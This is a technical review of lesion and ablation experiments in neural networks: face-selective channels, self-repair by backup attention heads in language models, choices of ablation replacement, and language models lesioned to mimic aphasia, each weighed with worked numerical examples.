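The same thing can happen with faces and objects. Suppose a network has two parts, X and Y, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Face recognition gets support of 0.7X + 0.3Y, and object recognition gets 0.3X + 0.7Y. Each task succeeds if its support is at least 0.6.

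| Lesion | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, succeeds | 1.00, succeeds |
| X removed | 0.30, fails | 0.70, succeeds |
| Y removed | 0.70, succeeds | 0.30, fails |
| X weakened by a fifth | 0.86, succeeds | 0.94, succeeds |
| Y removed and X weakened by a fifth | 0.56, fails | 0.24, fails |

Y contributes to face recognition, even though removing X and removing Y produce a perfect double dissociation. A researcher who saw only that dissociation might call X the face module and Y the object module. The researcher can discover Y's role in face recognition only by combining lesions, because slightly weakening X is harmless unless Y has also been removed, in which case it severely impairs face recognition.

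Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same part of his network and found that their effects varied. A researcher who makes many lesions and reports only those with the most lopsided effects may find a double dissociation by chance. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) repeats the general warning that single lesions can mislead researchers about causes, even when their effects form a double dissociation.

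Several kinds of evidence would help close the gap for face and object channels. A researcher could remove channels gradually and in combination, as in the table, and compare the results with those of many random lesions of equal size. Removing every channel in the layer except the face channels would test whether they can support face recognition on their own. If there are two mechanisms, the face channels should also receive most of their input from earlier face channels and pass little to the object outputs.

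Prince and colleagues provide part of this evidence. Besides the random lesions, they silenced the face units in the first five layers and left the sixth intact. Activation in the sixth layer dropped much more for faces than for other categories, so the face units form something like a route through the network. Prince and colleagues describe the routes as separable, but combined lesions could test how much the routes share.

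### Driving and suppressing a face region

An experimenter can lesion a group of units or force them to be active, much as neuroscientists activate neurons with electrical stimulation. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) did both in a model called Topo-Omni.

Topo-Omni is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a transformer that takes images, sound and text. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave every unit a fixed position on a two-dimensional sheet and trained the model further on 4,364 videos. They kept its answers close to those of the original model while minimising a spatial loss:

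$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac12\big(1-\operatorname{corr}(r_{ij},\,d_{ij})\big), \qquad d_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j}$$

Here r_ij is the correlation between the activations of units i and j. The loss is lowest when nearby units respond similarly, so units with similar preferences cluster in patches, as neurons do in cortex.

A localizer made of short videos identified a face region of 339 units. Its preference for faces was reliable but modest, with a d′ of 0.36. The region's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the fusiform face area, the best-known face region in the human brain.

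To intervene, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the average activations for the face videos minus the average for all the other videos. The result is a vector v that points from "other" towards "face". During a test, they changed the activations a of chosen units to

$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

A positive λ drives the units towards their face pattern and a negative λ suppresses it. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part of the model reduced face recognition almost to zero, while recognition of bodies, scenes and objects fell only a little. Suppressing the other regions left face recognition almost intact.

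AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the category-selective regions are necessary and sufficient for perceiving a category. A part is necessary for a task if the network can't do the task without it, and sufficient if the part is enough on its own. A unit can be sufficient for detecting a wheel without being necessary, if another unit is also enough, or necessary without being sufficient, if the network needs both units.

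The evidence that these units are necessary is weaker than it looks, because suppressing them can create a false signal instead of just removing the signal they carry. Suppose that a unit averages 5 for faces and 3 for everything else, so v is 2. With λ = −1, a face produces an activation of 3, the same as the average for images without faces. With λ = −2, it produces 1, which is a stronger "no face" signal than a typical photograph of a chair would produce. A model might recognise faces well enough without these units and still fail when their signal is false. Holding the units at their average activation would better test whether they are necessary.

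The driving experiment shows that this pattern of activity is enough to make the model report a face when everything else is intact. This kind of sufficiency is easy to achieve near the end of a network. Forcing AlexNet's red wolf unit to a high value makes the network label any image "red wolf", though that unit can't recognise a wolf without the layers before it. To claim that a region is sufficient for perceiving faces, a researcher would have to show that it can separate faces from other images while the other units in its layers are disabled. Melander and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they kept only the channels for black widow spiders.

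The experiments show that the face region has a strong and fairly specific influence on whether Topo-Omni reports a face. They do not establish the general claim about category-selective regions, particularly because the driving effects for bodies, scenes and objects were much weaker. The influence also does not depend on the sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can use localizers to perform similar ablations in ordinary networks, whose selective units are scattered.

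### Necessary and sufficient for predicting the brain

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, find that category-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to predict the responses of human brains. AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose finding sounds like the opposite, measured the model's output instead.

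They ran a standard human localizer on 35 networks. Every trained network had robust category-selective units and the untrained ones did not. They then compared these units with nine category-selective brain regions in eight people, using 515 photographs that all eight had seen. For each region, they compared the overall response to each photograph and the finer pattern of responses. They used the agreement between one person's brain and another's as the ceiling for these comparisons.

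| Median correlation | Between two people's brains | Between networks and brains |
|---|---|---|
| Overall response | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of responses | 0.47 | 0.21 |

No network reached the ceiling on either measure in any region. In the lesion tests, the category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the matching brain region. A unit can therefore pass the same localizer as a brain region without being the best predictor of that region's behaviour.

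The fusiform face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and the parahippocampal place area, a scene region, responds less to a scene if there are people in it. The networks' units reproduced neither pattern. These results come from a conference abstract, which leaves out most of the detail on individual networks, but they count against treating a successful localizer as proof that a network's face units work like the brain's.

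Accurately predicting brain activity doesn't identify the right units either. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two statistical models that predicted one person's fusiform face area from the same layer of AlexNet. One could use any mixture of units, with positive or negative weights, and the other had to use few units and only positive weights. Their predictions for new photographs were about equally accurate. But when they lesioned the 1% of units with the largest weights in each model, the two sets of losses across the 1,000 ImageNet categories had a correlation of only 0.149. The units from the sparse, positive model mattered for categories whose photographs include faces, such as trombones and balance beams, while those from the other model mattered for container ships and poles.

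### Recovery after retraining

All these experiments kept the weights frozen after the lesion. By contrast, Miao and Dobs took the network trained on faces and objects, removed its face channels, its object channels or both from the last convolutional layer, and then retrained it with the original data. In some runs they removed the channels only at the start, so that training could rebuild them. In others they kept the channels switched off throughout.

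After retraining, face recognition returned to its original level or better even with the face channels permanently off. The network recovered fully when the object channels were off as well. Performance declined only on a task left out of the retraining. Miao and Dobs conclude that the specialised channels are not strictly necessary.

The original lesions showed that the trained network depended on its face channels. The retraining is compatible with that result, since it shows that a network of the same design can learn to recognise faces without those particular channels.

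Which channels recovered the lost function depended on how the network was retrained. When the network could rebuild the missing channels, the old object channels became about as important for objects as before. The old face channels regained their role more fully when the network had to relearn both tasks than when it relearned faces alone. When the face channels stayed off, removing the object channels afterwards harmed object recognition about as much as it had in the original network, which suggests that face recognition had not simply taken them over. Miao and Dobs did not identify the channels that replaced the lost ones, so the network may have developed a new group of face channels or spread face recognition across many channels.

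## Attention heads whose removal is masked by later layers

Miao and Dobs's lesioned network recovered after they retrained it. In a language model, later layers can offset much of the loss from an ablated attention head within the same forward pass, without any change to the weights. Researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it while ablating heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

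### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

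A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other token by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the correct name's and found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

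Wang and colleagues traced this preference to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred, and others use that signal to steer attention away from that name. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) then attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name movers because they lower the score of the name they attend to.

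Ablating all three name movers, the heads thought to supply the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads then wrote the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation and named them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, one attended mainly to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

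### Direct and total effects

The final vector in a transformer is the sum of everything that the heads and feed-forward layers have added to it. With the last rescaling step held fixed, the correct token's logit is therefore also a sum:

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i w\cdot c_i$$

Here c_i is the vector that part i added, w is the direction that raises the correct token's score, and b is a constant. The term w·c_i is the direct effect of part i. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the part and lets everything after it run again. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

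$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.6, later layers have made up the rest of the loss, and self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

Ranking heads by total effect would place this head level with one that adds 0.6 and has no backup, although this head contributes more than three times as much in the intact model. A small ablation effect therefore does not show that a head has a small role, because ablation measures how well the model performs without the head, which depends on the later layers as much as on the head.

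A head's direct effect on the output excludes any influence it has through later layers. For example, the heads that steer attention away from "John" matter because they change what the name movers copy, and their direct effects don't include this. A researcher needs both ablation and direct-effect measurements to see whether a part acts on the output itself, through later parts, or in both ways.

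### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures across the layers of a 32-layer Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because ablating one part might also disrupt later parts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. The title refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads. For layers around the middle of the network, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the example above.

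Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from training with dropout. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. But dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2, even though it isn't necessary.

Part of the compensation came from feed-forward layers that work against the answer. In the intact model, some late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less once an ablation removes the attention output that favoured that token. McGrath and colleagues call the original lowering erasure. The same measured effect can therefore come from two different situations:

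| Contribution to the logit | Head before | Later parts before | Head after | Later parts after | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Removing a head may have little effect because other parts replace most of what it supplied (backup) or because later parts had already been cancelling most of its output (erasure). A researcher can distinguish the two cases by checking the later parts' direct effects before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found a mixture of the two that varied with depth. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, while the response to ablating layer 23 came almost entirely from feed-forward layers.

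### How much repair, and what produces it

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and measured the results on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was common among heads in later layers of several model families, but usually incomplete.

The compensation also varied widely from token to token. After the same head was ablated, later parts might compensate for almost nothing on one token but overcompensate on another, raising the correct token's logit. For one head in the smaller Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear correlation with the change in the logit. An average such as 70% can therefore differ greatly from the compensation on any single prediction.

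Some of this repair involves no head or neuron taking over a task. Just before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. This step is layer normalisation. The output of an important head often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

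$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 15 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it. If removing the head shortens the vector so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the expected drop of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, though they treat the figure as rough. In their list of findings, they instead describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, a different quantity. For the head that adds 2.0, 30% of the direct effect is 0.6, which is 43% of the 1.4 that later layers made up.

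Single neurons can also contribute a lot to self-repair, mostly by erasing less when a head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. But the most helpful neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair. Disabling one fixed set of neurons therefore cannot prevent self-repair.

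It is unclear why a model compensates for lesions it never undergoes in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the current vector is a rough guess at the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 the vector that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers usually remove it before it reaches the backups. The idea does not explain why heads that continue repeated sequences seem to lack such backups.

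### A response that was there before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They argue that the effect E of a later unit r follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

In this equation, λ is the strength of the signal that the ablation changes, own_r is the part of the unit's effect that does not depend on the signal, and γ_r is a fixed gain. If the gain is negative, the unit opposes the signal whenever it is present. Both rows of the earlier table fit a gain of −0.7. The backup has an own effect of 1.4, which a signal of 2.0 normally cancels, and the erasing part has an own effect of 0. On this account, an ablation reveals an existing dependence instead of switching something on.

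Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models judging factual claims, and 68 of 81 downstream directions followed it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights. The law predicts that halving the signal releases half of the compensation. A backup that switched on only after the main head was removed would contribute nothing when the signal was halved, so partial ablations are a good way to distinguish the two accounts.

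Newer models also show this kind of opposition without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions of the vectors that different layers add, on a scale from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the missing direction, most strongly early in the network. They warn that such an extreme change may trigger a separate kind of self-repair.

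GPT-2 was one of the two model families without this pattern, but it does have backup heads. Reversal between adjacent layers therefore cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also suggests that later heads compensate in more than one way. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect. The researchers then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads weakened again, but the backup heads did not contribute more. One equation may describe both responses, but the backup heads evidently depend on something besides direct input from the retrieval heads.

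### Finding the heads that single ablations miss

Removing a backup head alone changes little while the main heads still work. The duplicate wheel detectors discussed earlier pose the same problem, for which Shapley values offered one solution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. When 141 heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%, but this method requires already knowing which main heads to remove.

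Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for important heads in five recent Qwen and Gemma models that had to copy a website's name or internet address from a record in the prompt. They set each head to zero separately. As a check, they also ablated heads cumulatively, at each step adding the head whose removal caused the largest further loss. This can reveal a head whose importance depends on the others being absent. But they drew the candidates from the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated alone, so the search might miss a backup head that has little effect by itself.

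An ablation can also seem to have little effect because of the score used to measure it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeated the GPT-2 name task and ablated sparse autoencoder features that were selective for particular names. Ablation lowered the correct name's lead by 0.7, but removing fifteen such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The lead had averaged 3.73, so it could shrink considerably without changing the model's choice. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so other features could have carried the names too. These results could occur without any change in how later layers behave.

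### What to put in place of the removed activation

Every ablation replaces one activation with another, and the replacement can itself do damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two sources of harm, deletion (the loss of information about the input) and spoofing (the insertion of false or inconsistent information). Replacing a name mover head's activation with one from a sentence about Tom removes the head's support for "Mary", which is deletion, but may also promote "Tom", which is spoofing.

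One study compared several ways of replacing the activations of heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small on the name task. It measured loss as the difference between the ablated and intact models' predictions. The reference replacement was the activation from a matched sentence with the same wording but different names, which usually keeps the inserted activation consistent with the rest of the sentence.

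| Replacement | Question it answers | Rank correlation with the matched sentence | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the part adds nothing at all? | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over inputs | What if it adds only its average? | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random other input (resample) | What if it describes a different input? | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimised constant | How well can the model do if the part carries no information about the input? | 0.907 | 100% |
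| Value from a matched sentence | What if only the names differ? | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median part, setting the activation to zero increased the loss about nine times as much as replacing it with the best constant. Both replacements remove the same information, so all of the excess comes from spoofing. The importance rankings from zero ablation and from matched sentences correlated at only 0.59, so two researchers studying the same heads with different replacements could report quite different ones as the most important.

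Wang and colleagues avoided setting heads to zero because later layers may rely on a head's average output, and zeroing gave noisy results. Instead, they replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name was due but removed information about which name. A mean can still be an abnormal value, since a unit that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, which never occurs in normal use.

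Li and Janson find the constant for optimal ablation by adjusting it step by step to minimise the loss. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a random choice of constant, and its average loss cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. But the later layers still respond to the replacement during the search, so the best constant may be one that they compensate for especially well. Optimal ablation reduces the damage added by the replacement but does not remove the masking by later layers.

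Zero ablation is a particular problem for layer normalisation because it often shortens the final vector. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The scaling factor shrank on every token after zero ablation, on 98.75% of them after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resampling. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed during ablation.

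This advice does not apply to every network. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in their CIFAR-10 classifiers to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. A likely reason is that these units often output zero in normal use, whereas an attention head's output is almost never a vector of zeros.

### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Different ways of disabling a brain region can also produce different results. Hu and colleagues recount experiments on zebra finches, reported by Otchy and colleagues in 2015, in which suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing at once, whereas permanent lesions caused deficits that later disappeared. The sudden loss of input had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerated how much singing depended on the silenced region itself.

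Setting a head to zero resembles sudden silencing. Later layers receive a combination of values that may never have occurred in training, and their frozen weights cannot adjust to it. This disturbance increases the head's apparent importance, self-repair reduces it, and both can occur in one ablation. A fall of 0.6 in the logit might consist of 2.0 from the missing head and 0.3 from the disturbance, less 1.7 of compensation. The formula for self-repair would give only 1.4, the compensation minus the disturbance.

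The closest equivalent of the finches' recovery is retraining after an ablation, as in Miao and Dobs's experiment on face channels.

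## Language models lesioned and scored as aphasia patients

The experiments on attention heads mostly measured damage with a single number, the logit of the correct answer. A neurologist examining someone with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, also records the kinds of error the person makes. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with little grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored lesioned models for the same kinds of error and compared them with patients.

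Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used this approach in 1991, when they lesioned a small network trained to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. People with deep dyslexia may read "apricot" as "peach", and usually also confuse words that look alike. One explanation was that they had two separate injuries. In the network, a single lesion almost anywhere produced both kinds of error. The network had clean-up connections like those in Plaut's, and words with similar spellings started from nearby points, so after a small disturbance it could settle on a word with a similar meaning or a similar spelling. Symptoms that occur together may therefore reflect how a network computes rather than which part is missing.

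### Language units found with a brain localizer

An experimenter who wants to lesion language in a model must first decide which units to remove. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a localizer from brain-scanning studies. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a Llama 3 model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. They then selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences than for the strings.

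They ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models. Even the smallest lesion, about 160 units in that Llama model, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, while ablating the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. After a 1% lesion, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it completed the sentence correctly after a random lesion of the same size.

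The models depended on these units, but that doesn't show the units are specific to language, because a model that can only write "fool" would also be unable to explain a sum. The random control matched the number of units but not their usual activity, which had affected the results when Hayne and colleagues lesioned image classifiers.

The method was less successful outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried localizers for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for theory of mind in only four. In a larger test from the same laboratory, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) lesioned 1% of the units in 16 models (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*). Removing the units that the localizers selected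 harmed the matching abilities no more than removing random units. Removing units selected by the mathematics localizer even harmed theory of mind more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units hurt performance the most, possibly because values in the residual stream can be negative, so the units with the lowest values may carry strong signals. The theory-of-mind localizer had only ten stories per condition, which makes chance differences more likely. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localizer, so their results do not challenge the original language finding.

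Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much clearer divisions by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer instead of their preferred stimuli. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "the key" and "the keys", which call for "is" and "are". They estimated the importance of each feed-forward neuron as

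$$\text{importance} \approx (a_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{orig}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here a_orig and a_alt are the neuron's activations for the two prompts, and L is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The product estimates how much L would change if the alternative activation replaced the original. For each of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues then made this replacement in the top 0.1% of neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks. They did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

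| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Spoofing could exaggerate these losses, but mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Models with lesioned language neurons made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their reasoning abilities, while models with lesioned physical-reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of agreement share units in the model.

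### Simulating Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

Two studies with the same lead author tried to reproduce particular aphasias. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) lesioned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. In each layer, a router chooses eight experts for each token. The researchers damaged one expert at a time by overwriting its weights with random values. They used this method because injured brain tissue often remains active. They then tested how well the model could choose the grammatical sentence from a pair and judge how similar two sentences are in meaning.

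When the researchers damaged the 1,024 experts one at a time, the grammar score fell at least slightly for 1,020 of them, and the meaning score fell for 551. They then set aside four experts that were among the most important for both tests and damaged the rest in batches. Damaging the top tenth of the grammar experts reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%, where chance is 50%. Damaging the top tenth of the meaning experts reduced the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.57 to 0.11.

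Wang and colleagues asked the lesioned model for instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With the grammar lesion, it wrote "classic" five times in a row. With a 20% meaning lesion, it wrote about "the process of a process". They compared these answers with transcripts from patients with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and concluded that the lesions reliably reproduced the clinical patterns.

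The evidence for this is weak. Each of the two lesions removed about 100 experts, and the study describes no comparison with removing 100 random experts, which might also garble the text. The study reports each lesion's effect only on the test used to choose its experts, so we don't know whether either lesion spared the other ability.

The researchers also froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday conversations, which restored 44% of the lost grammar accuracy and 25% of the lost meaning score. As with Miao and Dobs's face channels, this recovery shows what the remaining experts can learn, not what they did before the lesion.

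In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added random lesions and a clinical score. They trained copies of OLMoE and of a similar model without experts on transcripts from patients with one of the two aphasias, and ranked the parts by how much they contributed to this training. They then lesioned up to 2% of the parts in the original models. Losing a part that helps a model learn to imitate Broca's aphasia would not necessarily cause that aphasia.

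The score came from text versions of items in the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test with a maximum of 100. A person who scores below 93.8 counts as having aphasia. The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, so losing about one point would put them in the clinical range. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random ones did. In the model without experts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score more. The total score measures the severity of aphasia and can't identify its type.

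The evidence for two distinct types therefore rests mainly on sample answers. For example, OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes". A separate classifier assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, which had no lesions.

### Lesions to seven weight matrices

Clinical aphasia tests rely on speech and pictures, which a text-only model cannot handle. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), an earlier paper from Roll's group, adapts a short clinical test to text with the help of speech-language pathologists. The tasks are to write a short passage, repeat phrases, and answer questions that test understanding of words and sentences. For each answer, a scorer marks 21 symptoms as present or absent. Roll and colleagues used 20 of the battery's prompts and had Google's language model Gemini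 2.5 Flash score the answers.

They lesioned five versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, each with about one billion parameters. In every layer they targeted seven weight matrices (tables of weights), one at a time. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine how much weight a head gives each earlier token, and the value and output matrices determine what information it brings in. The other three are the gate (G), up (U) and down (D) matrices of the feed-forward layer, which computes

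$$m(x) = D\big[f(Gx)\odot Ux\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers element by element. Roll and colleagues set each weight in the chosen matrix to zero with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, including repeats, and the main comparisons use 44,527 of them.

Attention and feed-forward lesions did similar amounts of damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. To compare the mixtures of symptoms, Roll and colleagues calculated the distance between the two lists of symptom rates, p and q:

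$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2}$$

The distance was 3.7 percentage points, equivalent to each of the 21 symptoms differing by about 0.8 points. It rose to 8 points when they zeroed the whole matrix. The difference was in the same general direction in all five models and remained after they adjusted for the total number of symptoms. But it is too small to diagnose a single lesion. A classifier given one lesion's symptom rates could tell attention damage from feed-forward damage only 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

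Feed-forward lesions more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and answers that drifted off topic. Roll and colleagues associate attention lesions with problems with fluency and word form. Their matched comparison doesn't fully support this, because false starts, a fluency symptom, were one point more common after feed-forward lesions.

The depth of the lesion also affected the symptoms. Missing function words and word endings were most common after lesions to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning peaked in the first half of the network. Fluency and word-form problems peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers determine meaning and grammar, while later ones handle the details of wording. But an early lesion also distorts the input to every later layer, so it may do more damage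 even if the early layer itself is no more important. The peak for word-form symptoms is uncertain, because each of these symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average.

Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. The mixture of symptoms changed much less, with a correlation of 0.86 between the tuned and untuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but lesions to several layers at once did. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights in those layers produced repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the key weights. Later layers may compensate for one damaged layer, as they do for an ablated head, but this experiment can't distinguish compensation from a lesion that is too small.

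### A similar diagnosis with different symptoms

For comparison, Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews and stories. They took 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The table gives the average symptom rate in each category for human stories and for the models' answers to similar prompts.

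| Symptom category | Human stories | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word form | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The intact models had almost the same average rates as the lesioned ones, so most of these symptoms were not effects of the lesions. The averages include many mild lesions and lesions to late layers, which hide the effects of the severe ones. The difference between attention and feed-forward lesions remained after Roll and colleagues subtracted each model's intact scores. But the table gives reason to doubt any claim of aphasia based on a lesioned model's symptoms without comparing them to the intact model's.

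Roll and colleagues found some resemblance between the lesioned models' symptoms and human diagnoses. They compared symptom profiles with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles contain symptoms in the same proportions, regardless of how many symptoms there are. Before comparing the profiles, they subtracted each one's average. Broca's aphasia was most similar to gate lesions (0.67) and Wernicke's to up lesions (0.59). Only the match (0.81) between key lesions and anomic aphasia, in which people have trouble finding words, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Key lesions also had a similarity of 0.70 to people without aphasia, higher than the best match for Broca's.

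A lesioned model can be closest to one diagnosis and still have very different symptoms. The invented rates below show how, using cosine similarity without subtracting the average:

| | Broca's | Wernicke's | Lesioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function words | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| Unclear meaning | 15% | 45% | 1% |
| Repetition | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Similarity to the model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |

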